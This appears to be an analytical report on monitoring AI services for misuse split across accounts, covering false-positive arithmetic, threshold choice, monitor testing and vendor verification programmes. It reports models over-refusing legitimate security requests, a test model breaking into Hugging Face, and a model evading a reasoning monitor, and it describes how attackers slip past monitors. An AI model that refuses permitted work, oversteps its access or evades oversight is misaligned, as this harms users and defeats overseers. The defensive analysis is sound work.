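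Another option is to make each new identity expensive. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *ZAPs* (2026) summarises Douceur's result that an open system without outside proof of identity can make these attacks expensive but cannot prevent them. The expense matters most to large operations. If each account cost $10, a network of 20,000 would cost $200,000, but six accounts, one for each of six functions, would cost only $60.

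Scoped permission limits an account to the functions it needs for a stated purpose. A company that tests its customers' systems might receive access only to security tools for those systems. Like the verification programme for Claude Mythos, scoped permission suits specialised work better than common functions such as file encryption.

The service can also control where code runs. If a coding agent must build and run the program in an environment the provider operates, a monitor can review the code and watch what the program does, which provides evidence that separate requests do not contain. The environment can also restrict the program's access to files and networks. These measures do not help once a user has copied the code to another computer, so they suit hosted agents much better than ordinary chat.

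## Setting alarm thresholds when malicious users are rare

The service has to choose the score at which it acts, whether its monitor scores conversations, accounts or clusters of accounts. When nearly all users are innocent, even an accurate monitor can flag far more innocent people than attackers. The right threshold therefore depends on how rare attackers are and on what the service does to the accounts it flags.

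### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 active accounts in a month, and 100 of them are malicious. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and flags 1% of legitimate accounts. It flags 80 malicious accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, is 80/10,079, or about 0.8%. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false flags, and precision would be about 44%.

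In general, let *π* be the share of accounts that are malicious, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

When attackers are rare, 1 − *π* is close to 1, so half the flags are correct only if the false-positive rate *F* is about as small as *πR*, which is 0.008% in this example. Better recall hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 attackers but still flagged 1% of innocent users would have a precision of only about 1%.

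This argument comes from research on intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion record and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

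Because providers don't know how rare attackers are on their services, the table keeps the same monitor and changes only the number of attackers.

| Malicious accounts per million | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,008 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 10,079 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 10,790 | 7.4% |

The number of flags barely changes while precision changes nearly a hundredfold, so a provider can't tell from that number whether it has many attackers or few. It has to investigate a sample of the flagged accounts.

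Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but it usually reduces recall too, as it did for the online monitor in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues. Cutting the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.01% while keeping 80% recall, as in the example above, would normally require a better detector or more evidence.

### What a second review adds

A service can get more evidence by checking flagged accounts again. Suppose a second monitor reviews all 10,079 flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 72 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so precision rises from 0.8% to about 42%. Recall drops from 80% to 72%, because the second monitor discards eight attackers and doesn't review the 20 that the first one missed.

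This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently, meaning the second is no more likely to flag an innocent account that the first wrongly flagged than to flag any other innocent account. Similar models may not meet this condition. For example, both could flag a malware analyst for pasting ransomware into a chat. If the second monitor kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be only 3.5%.

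A provider can avoid relying on this assumption by measuring the second monitor's errors on accounts the first has already flagged. Testing it on a random sample of legitimate accounts would make it look more accurate than it is, since most of them are easy to judge.

Giving the second stage different evidence, such as related sessions, should also help. Using a different method may help less than expected. For example, Google's probe and the language model that checks its uncertain cases both rely on Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses.

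The provider could also wait for more signals before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. In a simple version, an AI service would act only if its monitor flagged the same account in two successive months. If the monitor's errors were independent from month to month, it would flag 64 attackers and about 100 innocent users both times. But a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, will probably do similar work next month and trigger the same alarm. Waiting also gives an attacker another month to collect components.

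### Requests, sessions and accounts

A false-positive rate means little unless we know what unit it is measured over. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and asked how much data a detector should examine before we can say that it has missed an intrusion. For AI services, the unit also determines how often the monitor flags innocent people. The table shows a legitimate user's chance of at least one false flag in a month, assuming errors on different requests are independent.

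| False-positive rate per request | 100 requests | 1,000 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per request can still regularly interrupt a programmer who uses a coding agent, because an agent can send hundreds of requests during one task. A person who asks a few questions a day may never see a false alarm from the same monitor.

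The base rate also depends on whether a monitor flags requests or accounts. Suppose each of the million accounts sends 1,000 requests a month, and each malicious account sends ten that belong to an attack. Only one request in a million then belongs to an attack, although one account in 10,000 is malicious. With 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a monitor that flags requests would produce 800 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones a month. Its precision would be 0.8%, compared with 44% for a monitor that flagged accounts at the same rates.

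In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because someone whose work triggers one will probably trigger more. Fewer people are falsely flagged than the table shows, but those people are flagged repeatedly. A service that suspends users after a fixed number of flags could therefore suspend the people whose legitimate work most resembles an attack.

An account-level false-positive rate also needs a time period. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts each month, and the errors are independent from month to month, about 11% of those accounts will be flagged at least once within a year.

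The size of the group matters to whoever reviews the flags. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta in November 2026. It helps customers whose data Anthropic does not retain to spot misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This addresses a serious gap in account-level monitoring. But for a customer with 500 employees, a 1% monthly false-positive rate would produce about five false flags a month, and at the base rate in the example, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of the 500 was malicious.

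### The people a monitor flags by mistake

False alarms mostly affect people whose work involves or resembles attacks. Penetration testers ask how to break into systems, and malware analysts paste in malicious code to learn what it does. Teachers prepare demonstrations of attacks, and students work through them. System administrators write programs that change settings on hundreds of computers at once, which an attacker might also want to do.

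*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often models refuse legitimate security requests. It examined 2,390 single-turn conversations from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis.

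Models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of their other requests. Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when a request was sensitive, which would explain some of the difference. When the researchers removed these mentions and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may refuse a request on the first attempt and answer it on the second.

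Campbell and colleagues also report that models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of requests without them. But these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such terms, and that they made up roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Removing suspicious words from a filter would therefore have prevented few refusals. The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, but it seems to be based on only about ten requests.

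The study's absolute rates are out of date because it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. It also counted vague answers as refusals. The study is still useful evidence about which kinds of legitimate work are hardest to distinguish from an attack, although it measured the models' own refusals, not the errors of a separate monitor.

More recent evidence is mostly complaints. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes reports from May to July of interrupted sessions, hidden responses and flagged accounts. Those affected included security professionals, engineers who keep online services running, and game designers. On 9 July, a new release began treating ordinary code uploads to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. A false-positive rate measured before an update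 may therefore be badly wrong afterwards.

Some false alarms prevent people from fixing the flaws that attackers use. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were working on. It found one that could be fixed by changing one line, but the safeguards stopped it before it could finish. The engineer could have applied for an exemption from the safeguards, but objected to waiting, having their identity checked and giving up any exemption from data retention.

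A refusal can do more damage during an attack. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and that switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the staff's response. Few organisations could switch models so quickly. Campbell and colleagues add that an autonomous defensive agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request, and could fail without anyone noticing.

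These complaints show what kinds of work safeguards interrupt, but not how often, because people rarely write about requests that went through. They also contain little about teachers. Cisco Talos advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests. A provider could use such records to find the groups most harmed by its monitor, then check the pattern with matched benign requests.

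### Different thresholds for different actions

A single threshold for every action would either let too many attackers through or suspend too many innocent users. Let *p* be the probability that an account is malicious, given its score. Let *b* be the benefit of taking an action against an attacker, and *c* the cost of taking it against an innocent user. The action is worthwhile if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

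*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The values in this table are invented, but they show how much the required probability can differ.

| Action | Cost if the user is innocent (*c*) | Benefit if the user is malicious (*b*) | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Review by a person | 2 | 50 | 3.8% |
| Temporary block on some requests | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Account suspension | 400 | 100 | 80% |

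In the example of a million accounts, 0.8% of the first monitor's flags are correct. The average flag therefore justifies another automated check but not a human review. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing all 10,079 flags would take about 2,520 hours a month. Reviewing the 172 flags left after the second check would take 43 hours, and because 42% of them are correct, each would justify a review or a temporary block. Suspending all 172 accounts would shut out about 100 innocent users.

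Human review could make suspension reasonable. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, the service would suspend about 68 attackers and two innocent users. This again assumes the reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the monitors, which is doubtful if they see only a summary that one of the monitors wrote.

These averages hide differences between accounts. A set of flagged accounts with 42% precision may include some that are almost certainly malicious and others, just above the threshold, that have a 5% chance of being malicious. The provider should therefore estimate the probability at each score instead of applying the average to every flagged account.

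Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously if too many are false. Axelsson thought that most operators would lose faith in a system whose alarms were wrong half the time. His evidence came from settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested this in computer security. People who review flags all day may tolerate more false ones than a plant operator interrupted by an alarm, but they could still start dismissing cases too quickly.

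The threshold also depends on how much harm the model could do, because stopping an attacker matters more when the model is more dangerous. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 makes sense if Opus 5 is less useful to attackers. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes Opus 5 as nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them.

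Governments can also influence the choice. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) recounts that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable's public release in June 2026. When the model returned, Anthropic said a new guardrail would reject some benign requests. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the software security company Corridor, complained that the government's restrictions had made models harder to use for defence.

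In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) wants providers to make advanced cyber capabilities widely available and to rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. This approach suits services with few malicious users in one respect, because closer monitoring burdens an innocent user much less than a refusal does. But he also expects attackers to avoid closed models because providers watch them. If so, malicious accounts will be even rarer on these services, and a larger share of alarms will be false. The response must also be fast, because a user who has already copied the last component loses little when the provider closes the account.

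For that reason, a service may need to block some requests before a reviewer can look at them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing each request's possible harm, defensive benefit and technical complexity, and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. A service following this approach could act on weaker suspicion when few legitimate users need the requested function.

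## Testing whether the monitoring works

A provider sets its thresholds using recall and false-positive rates measured in tests, so a badly designed test can lead it to trust a monitor that catches almost nothing. An outside assessor faces the same problem when judging a provider's claims. Both can use the procedure below.

### A procedure for an assessor

1. Define the prohibited outcome, for example a program that combines certain functions and passes a test of the whole. Without a definition, a provider can count any blocked request as a success, even if the attacker still got a working program.
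2. Fix the span that the monitor observes, and record how the service links requests within it. If the test gives the monitor an attacker's complete history, the result doesn't apply to a service that would see that history under six unconnected accounts.
3. Build the attack cases in a closed environment with no real targets, and check that the combined answers work. Otherwise the monitor may get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.
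4. Add matched benign requests and ordinary traffic. Without matched benign requests, a monitor may appear to succeed by blocking a useful function for everyone. Without ordinary traffic, the assessor can't see how often it interrupts unrelated work.
5. Set the thresholds on separate data, then leave them alone. A threshold chosen on the test cases fits their peculiarities and will probably do worse later.
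6. Measure recall, the false-positive rate for each kind of legitimate traffic, the time to detection, and what the attacker had obtained by then. Recall alone does not show how late a block came.
7. Repeat the test with people who know how the defence works. The first round covers only attackers who do not adapt to it.

The third step matters because some attacks fail even without a monitor. Sun and colleagues screened 491 programming tasks with no monitor in place, and the combined answers worked for only 262 of them. If they had kept the other 229 as attack cases and counted each failure as a stopped attack, a monitor that did nothing would have seemed to stop 47% of attacks.

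### Choosing the legitimate traffic

A matched benign request should ask for the same function as the attacker's request, not just be about the same subject. To check this, Sun and colleagues had models write benign requests in different languages and business settings, sent each one to the service, and accepted it only if the returned code passed the tests they had used for the attacker's request. Of 45,877 candidates, 26,817 passed.

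Their results also show why an assessor needs separate limits for matched and ordinary requests. Some settings of their version of TwinGate blocked no more than 1% of matched benign requests but 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. An assessor who looked only at matched requests would have approved the monitor at those settings. Another monitor used nearly all of its 0.5% allowance on ordinary traffic while blocking no matched requests and no attacks.

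Combining the two groups into one false-positive rate can hide a severe problem. On task families that the monitors had not seen, the monitor with an exact list of functions stopped every attack but also blocked 25.5% of matched benign requests. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of legitimate traffic, so these blocks would have raised the overall false-positive rate by 0.016 percentage points.

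The ordinary traffic should also include harmless requests that look suspicious. Sun and colleagues used 1.2 million requests, not filtered for safety, from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They also used 300,000 requests from two other collections, but kept only those that three safety classifiers all judged safe. That filter removes the requests most likely to cause false alarms, so a false-positive rate measured on what remains would probably be too low. The limit on ordinary traffic therefore used the WildChat requests.

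### A detector that recognised a template

Even carefully matched requests can contain a clue that real traffic would lack. In the main test by Sun and colleagues, a simple detector based on words and short character sequences scored 81 requests from the original attacks and 2,491 matched benign ones. Its AUC was 0.9999, which means it wrongly ranked only about 20 of the 201,771 possible pairs of one attack request and one benign request.

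The result came from how the researchers had made the data. Every matched benign request opened with the same 162 characters, and none of the original attack requests did. The detector could therefore tell the two groups apart without learning anything about what the user wanted. Sun and colleagues removed the background passage that began with this text, along with a closing line, and ran the detector again. The AUC fell to 0.4889 (95% confidence interval 0.424 to 0.554), so the detector was no better than chance.

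The shared text also affected more sophisticated monitors. Four monitors based on language models read only the first 400 characters of each request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 benign requests, those characters all came from the background passage, so the monitors never read the request itself. When the researchers removed the passage, the AUC of the monitor that kept a running summary fell from 0.991 to 0.533.

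This can happen in any synthetic test where one process produces the attacks and another produces the benign requests. A detector may learn to tell the two processes apart, which is useless on a real service, where attackers and legitimate users both write their own requests. Other clues may remain after one is removed. Sun and colleagues found a second one: some detectors rated requests written by the attacker's model as less suspicious than those written by the service's model, which would have helped attackers.

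Before testing any serious monitor, an assessor can quickly check whether the data contains clues, unrelated to the requested function, that distinguish attacks from benign requests. One check is to train a simple word-based detector on the data and see whether it scores almost perfectly. Another is to delete the part of each request that asks for the function. If a detector can still separate attacks from matched benign requests, it must be using those clues.

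The researchers gave the attacker's role to different requests in turn, which prevents a detector from using such clues. But this also removes any clues that real attackers would leave, so the results may underestimate how well a detector would catch careless attackers.

### Thresholds that fail on new tasks

Pramod and colleagues measured how much choosing a threshold on the test data improves the results. For their main results, they picked the threshold that gave the most well-timed alarms on the test conversations. When they chose the threshold on separate conversations instead, the share of attacks with a well-timed alarm fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

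False positives can change far more. The running-summary monitor tested by Sun and colleagues, with its threshold set for the 1% limit, blocked 0.64% of matched benign requests in the main test but 64.7% on the unseen task families. Attack success on those families was only 2.5%, so a summary that left out false positives would make the monitor look excellent.

The main test was easier partly because its tasks came from the same broad groups as tasks in the training and calibration data. An assessor should therefore keep some groups entirely out of the data used to set thresholds, and avoid dividing any one user's requests between that data and the test data.

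Better calibration would not have made these monitors effective. When Sun and colleagues chose new thresholds directly on the unseen families, which favours the monitors, at least 96% of attacks still succeeded under the 1% limit.

### Measuring how much the attacker obtained

Assessors should report the share of attacks that are completed, whether the monitor blocks them too late or misses them entirely, because the average time to detection doesn't show this. Suppose an attack needs five functions. One monitor blocks half of attacks after two functions and the other half after all five. A second monitor blocks half after three and half after four. Both block after an average of 3.5 functions, but half of the attackers finish under the first monitor and none finish under the second.

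Brown and colleagues (2026) labelled the stage each attack had reached when a standard monitor caught it. When an attack was divided within one conversation, the monitor caught it, on average, while the attacker was still gaining access. When the attack was spread over separate sessions, the attacker could carry out nearly all of it before the monitor caught it. The stage reached is easier to interpret than the number of steps taken, because a single step may do no harm or may complete the attack.

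Timing results also depend on who labels the start of the harm. Pramod and colleagues used language models to do this, and two different models chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 conversations they both labelled. Accepting alarms up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on the monitor.

Large test sets can also provide less evidence than their size suggests. In the main test by Sun and colleagues, nearly 1.3 million benign events came from 2,491 requests, each replayed 512 times. The researchers sensibly based their confidence intervals on the 19 groups of related tasks. All five runs of the test by Brown and colleagues used the same 50 attack tasks. With 50 independent tasks, a recall of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 92%.

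### Repeating the test against informed testers

A fixed set of attacks does not show how a monitor performs against someone trying to defeat it, a limitation Pramod and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark. Brown and colleagues ran a more demanding two-month exercise, in which informed testers made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. The researchers changed the monitor in response. An assessor would want new testers to try the changed version, since a fix may work only against the attacks that prompted it.

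The test should also allow repeated attempts. In a setting that favoured the monitors, Sun and colleagues found that the word-based monitor held attack success to about 9% when attackers had one attempt at each function, but success rose to about 99% when they had two. They included this setting to check that their benchmark could show when a defence works. This is good practice, because a test that every monitor fails may be impossible to pass.

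Providers also need to repeat tests when the model changes. Forkast reports that when testers told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to try to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught nearly all of its attempts. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of attempts by the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra. It detects misbehaviour by the model rather than the user, but a misuse monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning could lose accuracy in the same way.

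### What the substitutes for malware can establish

Researchers rarely test monitors on people building real malware, so they use substitutes. Brown and colleagues (2026) used exercises from security competitions. Another version of that study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), used difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that models consistently refused. Sun and colleagues used synthetic programming tasks, and DecompBench, by Kothamasu and colleagues, used tasks in a simulated company.

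| Substitute | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Security competitions | Whether a monitor notices a long attack with a clear finish, and how far the attack gets first | Whether it notices someone building a program from common functions |
| Synthetic programming tasks | Whether each answer works, whether the parts fit together, and whether the monitor blocks legitimate users of the same function | How real attackers word requests, or how they debug a large program over weeks |
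| Question sets | Whether splitting a question gets an answer, and whether the parts look suspicious | Whether anyone can turn the answers into working software |
| Simulated company tasks | Whether an agent completes or refuses a harmful series of actions | How well an account-level monitor works, unless researchers add one along with legitimate users |

Synthetic programming tasks come closest to malware made from separate components. But the tasks Sun and colleagues used required combining only two to six outputs, which is much simpler than integrating a full program. An assessor could get closer by choosing a harmless but complicated program and instructing the monitor to treat it as prohibited. Testers would then build and debug the program over many sessions while other users requested the same functions for other projects. This would test detection across a whole project without producing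 malware.

These substitutes also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired its internal competition exercises and another cybersecurity benchmark because models had become too good at them. On a third benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that prior knowledge inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. Similarly, a monitoring test becomes outdated when a freely available model can solve its exercises. An attacker would then not need the monitored service, so catching the attack there would prevent little harm.

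### What providers and outside bodies have tested

The jailbreak tests in the Astra system card measure how well the model resists jailbreaks without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, so they don't show whether OpenAI would notice a user who kept trying. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. How much this helps depends on how accurately OpenAI flags users.

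One evaluation in the card comes closer to account-level monitoring. OpenAI tested Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. But the test conversations concerned self-harm and violence, where a user's statements may reveal distress or intent. Requests for ordinary software functions may contain no comparable signal, so success on this test would be weak evidence that the safeguard can detect malware assembled from them.

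Outside organisations have tested other parts of the system. According to the card, the security company Irregular tested Astra's cyber capabilities, Gray Swan tested its resistance to instructions hidden in outside material, and SecureBio tested its biological capabilities and refusals. The UK's AISI has also assessed OpenAI's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an assessment of offensive ability, and Forkast reports that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulated environments. These tests help show how much damage a misused model could do, but not whether the provider would detect the person misusing it.

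OpenAI has made one claim about its production safeguards as a whole. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That incident involved OpenAI's own agents during an evaluation, not a customer dividing up a task. Testing against one known incident also cannot measure recall or the false-positive rate.

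None of the published results described so far measures how well a provider detects malicious accounts on live traffic. The providers' case reports show that they catch some attackers, but not what share they catch. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's safeguards triggered comes from real use, but it doesn't measure missed attacks, and Anthropic has not published the precision and recall of its reports on whole accounts.

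Live recall is hard to measure because someone has to find the attackers that the monitor missed. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the monitor missed 20 of 100 attackers. Reviewers choosing unflagged accounts at random would have to check about 50,000 to find one. At 15 minutes per account, that would take more than 12,000 hours. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from accounts just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, but they would still tend to miss attackers whose accounts look ordinary.

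Planting test cases would take less work. With the provider's permission, testers could build the harmless forbidden program through new accounts on the live service, without telling the reviewers which accounts they were using. This would measure recall in real traffic and would count any cases the reviewers misjudged. The result would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers, so the provider would still need some random sampling.

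### Checklist for a monitoring claim

A provider that says its monitoring catches decomposition attacks should state:

- the prohibited outcome, and whether a successful attack meant a working result or only a complete set of answers;
- the span observed, how the service links requests within it, and what share of traffic this covers;
- the number of distinct attack tasks and legitimate users, with confidence intervals;
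- recall, and the share of attacks that finished before the block;
- separate false-positive rates for matched benign requests and ordinary traffic, each with its unit and time period;
- which data it used to set the thresholds, and the results on kinds of task absent from that data;
- what the testers knew about the defence, and whether they could try again or open new accounts;
- the versions of the model and monitor, and the date of the test.

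## What to do once an account is flagged

Even a monitor that does well in testing will flag many legitimate developers, so a flag alone rarely justifies closing an account. A provider needs milder responses that slow an attacker without doing much harm to an innocent user, and a way to learn more about who is behind the account. For security work, OpenAI and Anthropic now do this largely by verifying users in advance.

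### Responses from mildest to most severe

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Who suffers if it is wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safely, leaving out or changing the riskiest part | Weak suspicion about a dual-use request | A user who needs the missing part | Supply the rest after an explanation |
| Refuse the request | The request breaks a rule, or would complete a harmful set of functions | One user, on one task | Answer it after review |
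| Limit tools | An agent takes suspicious actions, such as contacting unfamiliar machines | Users with automated work in progress | Restore the tools and rerun the work |
| Move the user to a less capable model | Suspicion about work that the weaker model cannot do | Users who get worse code, perhaps without knowing why | Switch the model back |
| Ask for verification | Repeated dual-use requests that a legitimate job would explain | People who cannot or will not identify themselves | Accept other evidence |
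| Suspend the account | A reviewer finds no plausible innocent explanation, or someone has stolen the account | Everyone who shares the account, and their customers | Restore the account and correct its record |
| Share indicators with other firms | A confirmed link to harmful activity | Anyone whose server or code matches, at every firm that acts on the warning | Send a correction to every recipient |
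| Report to the authorities | Signs of a victim or an imminent attack, or a legal duty to report | The user, who may face an investigation | Correct the report, though the investigation may already have done harm |

A provider does not have to try these in order. If an agent is already breaking into a stranger's network, the provider should cut off the agent's tools immediately and ask for an explanation afterwards.

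The mildest responses work only while the attacker still needs something from the service. Once the attacker has every component, sharing indicators (technical details such as server addresses and features of the code) can help other firms recognise the finished malware. A provider that detects attacks late therefore has to rely more on the responses that are hardest to reverse.

Moving users to a weaker model has a similar limit. It makes sense for requests to find new software flaws, because the best models are much better at that, but an older model can write file encryption well. The service should also tell users about the switch, or they may spend hours looking for a fault in their own work. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for its security programme, safeguards can block, slow or reroute a request, and the user may see a message about a fallback model.

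Suspension can also come in stages. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, describes a system in which ChatGPT removes a flagged conversation, warns the user and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police. A pause after one flag is easier to defend for sexual material involving children, which has no legitimate equivalent, than for a malware component, which could also be part of a backup program.

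When a provider shares indicators, it should send details of the malware and its servers, and leave out the user's conversations unless they are necessary. It should also say how confident it is and when the warning expires. Criminals sometimes rent or hijack servers, and without an expiry date, the next renter or the rightful owner could stay on block lists for years.

### What the rules prohibit

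Anthropic sorts security work mainly by content. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* classed ransomware code and mass data theft as prohibited, reasoning that people almost always use them maliciously. It classed exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools as high-risk dual use. The service blocked both categories by default, but security professionals could apply to have the dual-use block lifted. In a September approval email to one customer, Anthropic (2026) repeated that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the customer's status.

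The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), put more emphasis on outcomes. They prohibit some uses at every level of access, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also prohibit any request that states a malicious intent, but this catches only people who reveal their purpose.

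OpenAI puts more weight on permission. Users of its security programme are supposed to work only on systems, accounts or data they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. The safeguards may still block requests they classify as offensive, abusive or too ambiguous. Both companies' general usage policies still apply to verified users.

Neither approach handles malware components well, since a programmer can write file encryption code without producing ransomware or touching anyone else's system. The companies consider the pattern of use mostly during enforcement, when OpenAI looks for the behaviour of known threat actors and Anthropic monitors the data it retains.

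A provider could state in its policy that it judges related requests together, and that individually permitted requests can add up to a prohibited activity. A reviewer would then have a rule to cite, and an honest user would know why the provider had asked about several ordinary pieces of code.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI then added tiers for people willing to give further proof that they are defenders. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic announced plans to expand its own programme the same month, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude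 Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and in October it replaced its single level of access with three.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review and checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Those seeking separate approval for advanced work | Vulnerability research, testing exploits and authorised security testing |
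| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Penetration testing and building offensive tools or exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's November guide, only Daybreak Red reduces Astra's refusals. Verified defenders on Blue who want fewer refusals have to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead, although OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals under Blue too.

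Approval for Blue also makes little difference to the most sensitive work, because it removes only the outer safeguards and the model itself still refuses. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. The test did not measure how reliably OpenAI chooses whom to approve.

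In November, OpenAI added a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it is a version of Astra, that OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, and that only selected Red customers could use it at launch. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, which is closer to what a monitor needs than identity alone.

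Anthropic asks for more evidence at each higher level of access. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

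Google competes for the same customers, but the only rival programme for vetted users that International Business Times names is Anthropic's.

### What verification adds, and whom it leaves out

Verification gives the service evidence about purpose when the requests are identical. Suppose 10 attackers and 1,000 legitimate testers ask for the same function, and one attacker and 600 testers pass verification. If the service answers only verified users, it refuses 90% of the attackers and 40% of the testers. That is an improvement, but the 400 refused testers are worse off than before if the service used to answer everyone.

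Some of those 400 people will be unable to qualify. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. It also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Anthropic limits independent researchers to Defense Access, which covers malware analysis but not developing offensive tools. It also requires the name on the evidence to match the applicant's, which could exclude researchers who have built their reputation under a pseudonym.

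Organisations can fail verification for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns about who might end up with a powerful capability, but an honest security firm cannot remove them by sending better documents.

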